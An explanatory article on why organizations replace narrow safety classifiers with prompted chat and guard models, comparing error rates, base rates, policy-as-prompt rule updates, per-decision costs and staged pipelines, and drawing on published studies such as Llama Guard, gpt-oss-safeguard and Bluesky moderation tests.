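# Why organizations replace narrow classifiers with chat models in safety-critical filtering

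## What a safety filter does and the kinds of model that can run one

A safety filter is software that checks items one at a time and flags those an organization considers harmful. Social media platforms run these filters on posts, banks on payments, security teams on email and system alerts, and AI companies on the requests people send to their models. For years the usual filter was a small machine-learning model trained for one task. Since 2023, organizations have given a growing share of the work to general chat models, the kind of large language model (LLM) behind ChatGPT and Claude, which they instruct in ordinary sentences.

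### From submission to verdict

Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers who want to filter posts with the company's Claude models, includes a test comment that tells another user to delete their post or hide, and adds, "I am coming after you and your family." A platform that receives such a comment passes it to a model, which estimates how likely the comment is to break the rules, often as a score between 0 and 1. The filter acts if the score is above a threshold the operator chose in advance.

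Deciding what to do with a flagged post is separate from detecting it. In Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one AI model predicts whether a post is hate speech or graphic violence, and another system then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to human reviewers. Comment software for news sites can be gentler. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* gives a default threshold of 0.8, and a commenter who scores above it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a moderator to review.

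Most operators also send doubtful cases to manual review. *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023), based on interviews with platforms and moderation vendors for the British regulator Ofcom, found that most had an "unsure" class for such cases. Budgets limit how many cases can go into that class. An operator could avoid almost all model errors by sending nearly everything to review, but there would not be enough moderators to clear the queue.

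At Meta, software sorts the queue so that reviewers see the most serious cases first, such as posts about terrorism or suicide and violating posts that are going viral, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Unclear cases go to people with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them on to specialists. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example, because judging it depends so much on how two people know each other; the threat above could be a bad joke between cousins.

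The last step is the appeal. Facebook's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) describes a process in which the company notifies users when it removes their posts, and they can ask for another review. A person carries out this review, typically within 24 hours.

### Three kinds of model

A narrow classifier is a model trained on labelled examples for one filtering task, and it returns only a category or a score. Most of the work comes before the model is trained. According to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), turning a written policy into a working filter requires guidelines and training for the people who label examples, a good dataset, and thresholds. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI built its moderation classifier this way in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Because harmful posts are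 rare, they added active learning, in which the partly trained model helps select the unlabelled items that people label next.

A classifier of this sort never receives the written rules. It learns them from the labels, so it also learns whatever the labellers misread. For the threatening comment, OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories. The score for "harassment/threatening" would probably be high and the others low. The service doesn't explain the scores. OpenAI tells developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, and says developers may need to recalibrate when it upgrades the model.

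A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) for safety labelling. The standard early example is Meta's Llama Guard. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started from Llama 2 7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters. Their in-house testers labelled about 14,000 pairs of prompts and responses, and the team used three quarters of them for training. Each training example contained the conversation to be judged, the required answer format, and the guidelines, written as numbered categories with plain descriptions of what is and is not allowed. In some examples the team deleted the violated category from the guidelines and changed the label to "safe", which taught the model to apply only the guidelines included in its input.

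Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a code for the category. The operator can also use the probability the model assigns to that first word as a score. Llama Guard would probably label the threat "unsafe" with the code for violence and hate. This is uncertain because the guideline for that category covers statements that encourage violence or help people plan it, but does not mention threats by name. An operator who wants threats covered can add a sentence about them to the guidelines without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues report some success with new policies supplied this way.

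A chat model is a general-purpose conversational model with no special training for filtering. The operator gives it instructions in a prompt, which in Anthropic's guide contains the comment, a list of unsafe categories, and an instruction to reply with three fields: whether there is a violation, which categories apply, and an explanation. A threat, for example, gets a verdict, a label such as "violent crimes", and a sentence explaining why. When the prompt also includes the written rules, the method is called policy-as-prompt.

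Engineers set a chat model's threshold in the prompt. In one version of the prompt in Anthropic's guide, the model assigns a risk level from 0 to 3, with the threat rated high and a comment about 5G phones controlling people rated medium. The sample prompt in Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* settles doubtful cases with the sentence "If you are unsure, say safe." An engineer can move a numerical threshold from 0.80 to 0.82 and count what changes, but can't adjust a sentence that finely.

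A chat model's general training also affects how it filters content. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Content moderation* warned that Claude might flag explicit material on an adult website even if the prompt allowed it.

The types overlap. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* describes OpenAI's current moderation classifier as a descendant of GPT-4o, a chat model. The classifier still counts as narrow because it takes no instructions and returns only flags and scores. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) divides 33 filtering systems for AI applications into just two groups, "specialized" systems and general models with a prompt. Its specialized group therefore includes both narrow classifiers and guard models such as Llama Guard.

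### Error rates and the base rate

A filter can fail by missing a harmful post or by flagging a harmless one. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. To predict what the review queue will contain, a moderator also needs to know the filter's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful before filtering.

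If 0.5% of 1,000,000 posts are harmful, there are 5,000 harmful posts and 995,000 harmless ones. The table compares two filters that both catch 95% of the harmful posts.

| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.3% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Harmful posts missed | 250 | 250 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,950 | 2,985 |
| All posts flagged | 14,700 | 7,735 |
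| Precision | 32% | 61% |

With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With a false-positive rate of 1%, two out of three flagged posts are innocent because innocent posts far outnumber harmful ones. If the filter deletes what it flags, nearly 10,000 people lose a post they were entitled to write. If it sends flagged posts to reviewers, they spend most of their time on innocent ones. Cutting the false-positive rate by 0.7 percentage points almost halves the queue. Raising the threshold usually lowers false positives too, but it also lets some harmful posts through, so the right-hand column describes a better model rather than just a higher threshold.

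Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless at this base rate. A filter that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate, which is higher than the 99.0% accuracy of the filter with the 1% false-positive rate.

Test results need the same care. Waibl and colleagues' main test set has 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, so almost any competent filter would show high precision on it. They sensibly report detection and false-positive rates separately, since neither depends on that mix. But with only 300 harmless requests, a 1% false-positive rate is three mistakes and a 0.3% rate is about one, so the difference between the table's two columns would be about two requests.

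The platforms that Winder and colleagues interviewed aimed for about 95% on balanced measures such as the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, but some used models that scored in the 70s. On live traffic with a base rate of 0.5%, the better filter in the table would have an F1 score of 75%.

### Four things called "replacement"

In the plainest sense of replacement, an operator switches off the classifier and sends everything to a chat model. Google Cloud recommends Gemini over a dedicated moderation service, saying that Gemini handles images, video and audio, catches sarcasm, and accepts custom policies. Demand for dedicated classifiers may be shrinking. Perspective, a widely used classifier for toxic comments, shuts down after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, cites "less demand for a standalone tool" as one reason in *Sunset Announcement and Transition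 Period*. Jigsaw does not say what former users have moved to, so the closure is weak evidence of a shift to chat models in particular.

More often, organizations keep the classifier and add a chat model behind it, an arrangement engineers call a staged pipeline. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would use LLMs for a second opinion on some content (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes this as the typical role of LLMs in live detection, in which small, fast models process all the content and the LLM handles ambiguous cases, such as sarcasm or complicated harassment.

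"Replacement" can also mean replacing human moderators. Bernard notes that TikTok said in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with staff keeping the most consequential decisions. In these cases, the classifier that screens content first may not change at all. Evidence for this kind of replacement is often cited to support the other kinds. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, found that Google's language models made accurate policy decisions compared with human raters, with accuracy ranging from 90.1% for harassment to 98.7% for election misinformation. This is evidence about whether a model can do a reviewer's job, but it doesn't show that the model outperforms a well-trained classifier.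 Reviewers' decisions also supply the labels used to train classifiers, so a chat model that takes over reviewing will supply those labels too.

Finally, a chat model can label or write examples for training a new classifier, without taking part in live decisions. Bernard describes how Sony PlayStation's classifiers tended to mark friendly mentions of minority groups as discriminatory, because those groups appeared mostly in abusive posts in the training data. Sony used LLMs to generate a more balanced set of examples, and wrongful flags fell without a matching rise in missed abuse. Kath and colleagues cite an experiment on media bias, a related problem, in which classifiers trained on labels from several LLMs outperformed the LLMs that had produced the labels.

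### A short history

Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers for moderation since about 2016, according to Bernard. In 2017 Google and Jigsaw released Perspective, a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of comments that human reviewers had labelled. Google's announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, illustrates the appeal with the New York Times, where a team read some 11,000 comments a day by hand and could open only about a tenth of articles to comments. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that the Times later tripled the number of articles open to comments with Perspective's help, and that Perspective is used almost two billion times a day. Winder and colleagues found that by 2023 the largest platforms were putting on the order of a thousand new models into service every day, while smaller ones tended to leave the work to vendors.

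In August 2023, OpenAI proposed a different method in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*. Policy experts write a rule and label a small "golden set" of examples, and GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, find the ambiguity in the rule, rewrite it and try again. OpenAI said this cut the policy cycle from months to hours, and suggested that at large volumes GPT-4's labels could train a much smaller model. It also acknowledged that the model's judgments might carry biases from training and said people should keep checking them. Llama Guard followed in December. By late 2025 there were reasoning models built to read a policy, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The one in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) takes an instruction,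 a policy and a post, and returns its reasoning, a label and a probability. Smaller policy-reading models also appeared. *CoPE* (2025), which presents one, describes classifiers as hard to update and off-the-shelf LLMs as slow, expensive and biased.

### The case for replacement

The argument for replacing a classifier with a chat model rests on five premises. Three of them, on speed, cost and staffing, are the reasons to switch, and the other two concern whether switching is safe. Full replacement requires all five. An operator who uses a chat model only to review items forwarded by a classifier can accept a higher cost per decision, because the classifier forwards few items. An operator who uses one only to label training data does not have to worry about attackers manipulating its live decisions.

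1. Rules change faster than engineers can retrain classifiers. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, argues that a new policy means relabelling data for weeks or months, whereas the operator of a policy-reading model edits a document. Willner co-founded a company that sells such a system. Winder and colleagues heard of large platforms that could get from fresh data to a working classifier in days, so the size of the advantage may depend on who is asking.

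2. The cost per decision is acceptable. Kath and colleagues consider it often too slow and too expensive for a large platform to run a big reasoning model over every post. How much that matters depends on the model and on how many items reach it.

3. The organization needs fewer specialists. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, points out that a team can build a filter on a ready-made LLM with no machine-learning expertise and no training examples. Somebody still has to write rules that a model can follow, which Willner calls the new bottleneck.

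4. The chat model makes no more mistakes than whatever it displaces. Wisniak knew of no independent research in April 2025 that confirmed the AI companies' claims about accuracy. Comparisons such as *BELLS-O* have since begun to fill the gap.

5. The operator can control the mistakes that remain. This takes confidence scores that match reality (calibration), the same verdict when the same post comes round again, resistance to prompt injection, meaning text inside a post that the model treats as an instruction, and decisions that a person can check afterwards. A filter may have a low average error rate and still fail on this count, for instance if spammers discover a phrase that gets anything through.

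## Rules written in a prompt instead of learned from labels

The case for replacement starts from the premise that rules change faster than engineers can retrain classifiers. To see what such a change involves, suppose a neighbourhood forum has a one-sentence rule: "Do not post another person's home address." A member writes, "The groomer at 14 Mill Lane hurt my dog. She works out of her front room, so go round tonight and let her know what you think." The address is both a home and a place of business. One moderator might remove the post while another leaves it up as an angry review, and each could defend the decision from the rule as written.

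The forum's owners settle it by adding two sentences: "You may post the address of a business that someone runs from home. You may not do so if you urge people to go there to confront or frighten anyone." The groomer post now breaks the rule, while a post that only tells people to avoid the groomer at 14 Mill Lane does not. The revision follows advice from Willner and Chakrabarti (2024). In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, they recommend defining every important term and stating what each category excludes as well as what it includes, usually with the exclusions first. They found that if a hate speech policy doesn't list the groups it protects, a model may leave out gender or add hobbyists.

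### The two update cycles

How soon the new wording affects live posts depends on the filter.

| | Narrow classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Policy staff rewrite the rule and the labelling guidelines | Policy staff rewrite the rule in the prompt |
| Training | People label new examples and correct old ones, then engineers retrain the model | None |
| Check | Engineers measure errors on labelled posts and reset the threshold | Policy staff compare the model's verdicts with a small expert-labelled set |
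| Release | Engineers deploy a new model | Engineers deploy a new prompt |

For the forum, labelling means finding posts about home businesses, some that urge a confrontation and some that don't, and reviewing old decisions. *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper by Spotify researchers, notes that relabelling old data is often impractical, so labels made under the previous rule can stay in the training set. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and a policy revision that added exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of them.

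A prompted model avoids that work, but the operator still has to check it. A small expert-labelled set, like the golden set in OpenAI's 2023 method, can help find a badly worded rule but is too small to measure well how often the filter will be wrong. If a model clears all 100 harmless posts in such a set, its false-positive rate on similar posts could still be as high as 3%, the usual 95% upper bound for that result. On a platform with a million posts, that could mean nearly 30,000 wrongful flags. To show that the rate is below 0.3%, the operator would need about 1,000 harmless posts with no errors, whichever kind of model it tests. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, that the time needed to write, evaluate and trial a new prompt limits how quickly an organization can adapt.

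Bad wording also matters more in a prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* points out that a large training set is redundant, so if a few labellers misread the rule, thousands of other labels dilute their mistakes. A prompt holds the only copy of the rule, so an unclear sentence can affect every post it covers from the moment of release, although the owners can fix it the same afternoon.

### Where labels are scarce

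The shorter cycle is most attractive to operators who couldn't train a good classifier. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged only 2.7% of them unsafe. At that rate, someone would have to read about 37,000 random posts to find 1,000 unsafe ones, and about 740,000 to find 1,000 examples of a harm that makes up a twentieth of unsafe posts. Active learning shortens the search, but it needs a partly trained model to start from. Operators can write a rule even when there are few examples, as with a dangerous stunt that began spreading last week, or none, as with a product that hasn't launched yet.

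It is less certain that the model will then catch rare harms. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models on posts that often broke several rules at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 0.79 across all labels pooled together, most of which were for common violations such as insults. When every category counted equally, its score fell to 0.54, because it did worse on rarer ones such as drug abuse and disability discrimination. Some of those categories had fewer than 50 examples, so the exact figure is uncertain, and newer models may do better. Still, an operator who uses a prompt because a harm is rare should test that harm separately, since a good overall score may not reflect how well the model catches it.

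### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that takes its rules from the prompt. It comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, and anyone can download and run either one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model receives a policy and some content, which can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. It returns a conclusion and its reasoning, although the reasoning can include policy language the developer never wrote. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could use it to look for fake reviews.

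The model is a public version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. This approach still needs expert labels, at least during development, but the labels teach the model to apply policies in general, so it can then try to apply one it has never encountered.

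OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to change its rules in live products faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns which risks are real. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

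OpenAI says reasoning from a written policy works especially well when a harm is new or changing and the policy has to adapt quickly, when a subject is too nuanced for smaller classifiers, when developers don't have enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk, or when good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

OpenAI's main test gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, 43.6% for the 20b version, 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. The two original gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained further to make the safeguard versions, scored about 32%, so the extra training raised scores by about 12 to 14 percentage points.

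The model may be more accurate on each policy than its 46.3% score suggests. If there were ten policies and mistakes on one were independent of mistakes on another, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right on about 46% of items. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on any single one is unknown. The published figure is probably too low for a forum with one rule, but it is more relevant to a large platform that applies many policies to the same post.

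OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be better for more complex risks. This seems to conflict with its advice to use the model in nuanced areas that smaller classifiers handle poorly. The most likely explanation is that the model has the advantage in difficult areas with few labels, but may lose it once an operator has collected enough labeled examples.

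A more recent result supports the stated limit. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on about 60,000 records that a panel of language models had labelled by applying a written policy, and another 107,000 scored by a larger model. On their own benchmark, the classifier beat gpt-oss-safeguard, which had the same policy in its prompt, by more than 10 F1 points. But the classifier still relied on prompted models to label its training data.

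There is less evidence for using prompted models in languages with few labels. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general-knowledge exam questions instead of classification. At its highest reasoning setting, the 120b version scored 83.5% in German and 60.2% in Yoruba. A model that understands a language poorly is unlikely to moderate it well, so prompted filters may work worst for the operators who have the fewest labels.

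### Whether a model applies the rule it is given

Editing a prompt only changes the filter if the model follows the text. A model might instead rely on a general sense of what is harmful, learned in training, and still look accurate as long as the operator's rules match that sense. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking items that broke a policy and deleting only the rules they broke. Nothing left in the policy prohibited the items, so the verdict should always have changed to "safe". With Qwen3-4B, a general model, it changed in 64% of cases, or 82% when the model reasoned first. With DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to accept custom policies, it changed in only 36%. Both models are small, and larger ones may follow the text more closely. But the guard model did worst, so training a model on policies doesn't guarantee that it will depend on them.

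Rules with exceptions are harder still. The forum's new rule allows the addresses of home businesses and then limits that permission. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested policies with a similar structure on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. A model had to name every rule that a conversation broke, and no others. At the easiest level, the policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, which brought the average to 29 rules, and the hardest rewrote the policies using invented concepts that models couldn't know from training. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right rules.

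| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The bottom row suggests that checking one rule at a time helps. When Zhang and colleagues queried gpt-oss-safeguard this way, with the relevant context already organized, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model could apply many of the rules individually but couldn't combine 29 of them. This method requires a separate query for each rule.

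The models often made mistakes that a hurried human reader might make. They matched keywords and missed that the chatbot was quoting or rejecting a statement. When a rule had exceptions, they tended to apply one because a single phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked the context that ruled it out. In the groomer post, "works out of her front room" could lead a model to apply the permission for home businesses and ignore the call to go round.

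These scores would exaggerate the problem for a filter that only has to flag or pass a conversation. The conversations broke about six rules each on average, so a model that found five of them would fail the test but still flag the conversation. Scores are much higher on tests that require only one overall verdict. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a four-billion-parameter guard model had an F1 score of 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, and Gemma 4 26B, a general model, scored 88.8. Scores also vary with the policy, so operators can't assume that a score on someone else's policy will hold for their own. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents another guard model that accepts written policies. Without reasoning, its F1 score ranged from 0.72 in a scenario about a game to 1.00 in one about language learning.

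Permissive rules also test whether a model will let through content it would normally flag. Dong and colleagues judged the same 2,000 posts under four sets of rules. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under rules for shopping reviews, which banned all insults, but 0.51 under rules for esports chat, which allowed most of them. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. That may be right, but precision also depends on the base rate. Fewer posts counted as harmful under the esports rules, because those rules allowed general insults, the most common violation in the set. Precision would therefore have fallen even if the model had followed both sets of rules equally well, so false-positive rates would have been better evidence.

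More detailed rules seem to help. Majumdar and colleagues first gave models only Bluesky's label definitions, then added its principles and detailed enforcement rules, about 3,000 words in total. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. The random sample contained only about two dozen harmful posts, so a few different verdicts would change these scores noticeably, but the drop in flagging appeared across models. In the Spotify test in *Policy-as-Prompt*, which used 2,115 requests for music playlists, GPT-4o-mini also became more accurate on average as the researchers added facts and examples to the policy, though the effect varied between categories.

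Guard models trained on a fixed list of harms adapted poorly to Bluesky's rules. Even with the full policy in its prompt, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Shieldstral, a guard model designed to work with different policies, caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged 34% of the sample.

Neumann and colleagues go further and argue that a prompted rule can never guarantee how a model will behave. One of their reasons is that the model also receives other instructions and is supposed to give priority to its developer's. The forum's owners may believe their rule is final when the developer's instructions can override it. They report no new measurements, and a trained classifier offers no guarantee either. The paper's warning about overconfidence is still fair, because it is easy to assume that a rule works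 when it reads well to the person who wrote it.

They and *Policy-as-Prompt* also raise the concern that organizations will start to write rules that models can apply instead of the rules the organizations want. If the forum's model keeps misjudging the sentence about confrontation, the simplest fix is to ban all street addresses. The filter would then make fewer mistakes, but it would also stop people from telling their neighbours where to find a good groomer.

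### Adding decided cases to the prompt

Showing the model how people decided similar cases can also clarify an ambiguous rule. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, studied this in a live system that screens content for AI safety. They extracted more than 105,000 short lessons from about 300,000 labelled examples. Each lesson describes a situation, a common mistake and the correct decision. For every new item, the system adds the ten most relevant lessons to the prompt.

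On 1,500 test items, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 82.1%. Most of this gain came from choosing the right category in a system with up to three levels. Among items that needed all three, the share labeled correctly at every level rose from 7.5% to 76.4%. The model was already good at separating harmful from harmless items. Its detection rate rose from 95.7% to 98.8%, and its false-positive rate rose from 6.4% to 7.1%.

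For a filter that only flags or passes content, that could be a bad trade. If the same rates held on a million posts of which 0.5% were harmful, the lessons would help catch about 155 more harmful posts but wrongly flag almost 7,000 more harmless ones. The test had only 566 harmless items, so the rise in false positives amounts to about four extra mistakes and could easily be chance. Using one shorter, fixed summary of the lessons for every item gave 69.4% accuracy and lowered the false-positive rate to 5.2%. An operator that needs precise categories, for example to send self-harm and fraud to different teams, would probably choose retrieval, while one that mainly wants fewer wrongful flags might prefer the summary.

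Majumdar and colleagues also saw over-flagging when they added the past decisions that most resembled each new Bluesky post. Typical examples of each violation worked better, and Gemini 3.5 did about as well with them as with the written policy (an F1 score of 0.59 against 0.60). The way the similar cases were selected probably explains some of the difference. They were all posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, while the safe examples came from a separate collection. The prompt therefore paired a harmless post with the violations it most resembled. A forum that used similar cases to judge the groomer post should include angry reviews that moderators had allowed.

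*Case as Judge* relies on precedents alone. Lu and colleagues first use a language model to reduce each post to its main claim, its topic and the phrases most likely to matter. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled posts. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label, and the new post receives the label with the most votes. No language model makes the final decision, and there is no written policy to interpret. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases so that they count toward their new labels.

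Lu and colleagues tested the system on hostility between men and women, where the offence is often implied. The table gives precision and then detection rate, each averaged over four levels of risk.

| | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the policy in its prompt | 50% / 50% | 46% / 46% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77% / 77% | 65% / 66% |
| *Case as Judge* | 85% / 84% | 83% / 83% |

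The fine-tuned model lost more than ten points when the rules changed, as the first premise predicts, but it still scored far higher than the prompted model, which used the same underlying language model. In this test, training on 40,000 examples helped more than being easy to update. A stronger chat model might narrow the gap. The results also cover only one subject on one platform, and the company that built the fine-tuned model measured them.

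*Case as Judge* held up best because its library contained the new decisions. The revision changed a fifth of all labels, so if the changes were spread evenly, somebody had to relabel about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases. The operator avoids retraining but still has to do this relabelling. The method also offers little help with a new harm, because the system sends a post to a human reviewer if none of the cases it finds is similar enough to count in the vote.

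## What each decision costs, and pipelines that use both kinds of model

An operator that keeps its rules in a prompt avoids most of the labelling and retraining, but it pays for a large model to read those rules again with every post. The second premise in the case for replacement is that this cost per decision is acceptable, which depends mostly on how many decisions the operator has to make.

A narrow classifier is expensive to build but cheap to run. The operator pays for labels, training and engineers before the filter makes its first decision, and for upkeep afterwards. *SafeChat*, a conference talk by Pereira published in August 2026, describes some of this work at DoorDash, a food delivery company that screens messages between customers and couriers. The team spent about six weeks just collecting messages and has since trained its classifier nine times.

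A chat model needs less preparation than a narrow classifier. Somebody has to write the prompt and test it on labelled examples (Pereira suggests about a thousand). Most of the cost comes later, because providers charge for every token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word.

### The break-even volume

The two options cost the same when the classifier's extra fixed cost equals what it saves on running costs:

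N = F / (c_chat − c_classifier)

The chat model and the classifier cost the same per year when N = F / (c_chat − c_classifier), where N is the number of decisions per year, F is the classifier's extra fixed cost per year, and c_chat and c_classifier are the costs of one decision. If the classifier adds $200,000 a year in fixed costs, and a decision costs $0.0005 with the chat model and $0.00001 with the classifier, they break even at about 408 million decisions a year, or 1.1 million a day. The chat model is cheaper only below that volume.

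These figures are illustrative, and chat model prices vary widely. The cost per decision depends on the list price and the number of tokens each decision uses. Dong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v3.1 used an average of 592 tokens when it answered directly. The table assumes 600 tokens per decision, the same price for every token, and the same classifier as before.

| Price per million tokens | Cost of one decision | Break-even volume |
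|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.00006 | 11 million a day |
| $1 | $0.0006 | 930,000 a day |
| $10 | $0.006 | 91,000 a day |

Reasoning first makes each decision more expensive. DeepSeek-v3.1 used 1,936 tokens when it reasoned first, which would cut each break-even volume in the table by about 70%. The real effect is probably larger, since providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which presents an early version of the filter around Anthropic's Claude, counts input and output tokens separately. Its trained input classifier reads the whole prompt and writes one token, while a prompted model that reasons first writes a varying number.

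The formula explains why small products tend to choose chat models. At $0.0005 per decision, a forum with 10,000 posts a day would pay about $1,800 a year, less than 1% of the cost of building the classifier. A platform with a billion posts a day would pay about $183 million a year for a chat model, compared with less than $4 million to run the classifier. Even if its classifiers cost ten times as much to build, the platform would save a great deal of money by building them.

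A policy with many rules lowers the break-even volume. If the operator checks one rule at a time, a policy with 29 rules needs 29 queries per post. At $0.0005 a query, the break-even volume drops to about 38,000 posts a day, although a classifier that covered all 29 rules would also cost more to build.

Falling AI prices could favour either chat models or classifiers. If the price per chat decision fell tenfold, to $0.00005, the break-even volume would rise to nearly 14 million decisions a day. But cheap chat models can also label training data, which makes classifiers cheaper. If that cut the classifier's fixed cost to $50,000 and the price of a chat decision stayed at $0.0005, the break-even volume would fall to about 280,000 a day.

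### Delay

DoorDash checks each message before delivering it, so a slow filter would disrupt the chat. Pereira puts the average LLM call at 2 to 10 seconds. The team wanted its classifier to classify 90% of messages in under a tenth of a second.

Reasoning adds to the delay and the cost. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, DeepSeek-v3.1 took 9.7 seconds per decision without reasoning and 70 seconds with it. With reasoning, its F1 score on posts that broke several rules fell from 0.83 to 0.68. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better with reasoning.

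An operator that can't delay a post can publish it and check it afterwards. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner this way, so users get a quick reply and the company can still step in. This is fine for a rude review but works less well for a threat, which does harm as soon as the target reads it.

### When the alternative is a person

A chat model can save money if it takes over work from human reviewers. If a reviewer costs $20 an hour and judges 100 posts in that time, each decision costs 20 cents, or 400 times the chat model's $0.0005. An operator that spends $20,000 writing and testing a prompt would recover that money after about 100,000 decisions. A platform that can't afford to run a chat model on every post may therefore still save money by using one for the review queue.

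These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that the model is as accurate as the reviewer and that nobody checks its work. If people recheck one decision in ten, the average cost per decision rises by 2 cents, which is 40 times the cost of the model itself. The saving then depends much more on how often people need to check the model than on the price of tokens.

### How a staged pipeline works

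A staged pipeline uses the chat model only where its judgment is likely to matter. First, the classifier scores every post. The operator sets a low threshold, so the classifier passes on almost anything suspicious and clears the rest. The chat model then judges the posts that the classifier passed on, and the operator acts on its verdict. If *s* is the share of posts passed on, the expected cost per post is:

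c_classifier + s × c_chat

The table covers a million posts, of which 0.5% are harmful. The chat model's false-positive rate is 3% here because the classifier has already removed the obviously harmless posts.

| | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Users submit | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Classifier passes on (99% detection, 10% false positives) | 4,950 | 99,500 |
| Chat model flags (95% detection, 3% false positives) | 4,703 | 2,985 |

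The classifier sends 10.4% of the posts to the chat model. At the prices used earlier, the pipeline costs about $62 per million posts, compared with $500 for the chat model alone.

The pipeline achieves this saving but catches slightly fewer harmful posts, 94% compared with the chat model's 95%. If the classifier catches a share r1 of harmful posts and the chat model catches a share r2 of those it receives, the pipeline catches r1 × r2, which here is 0.99 × 0.95. The chat model can't correct the classifier's misses because those posts never reach it. If the classifier caught only 80%, the pipeline could catch at most 80%, however good the chat model was.

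The operator can catch more harmful posts by lowering the classifier's threshold, but returns soon diminish. Passing another 100,000 posts to the chat model would cost $50 and recover at most the 50 harmful posts the classifier now misses, which is at least a dollar per post. That is a low price for catching a threat but perhaps too much for catching mild swearing.

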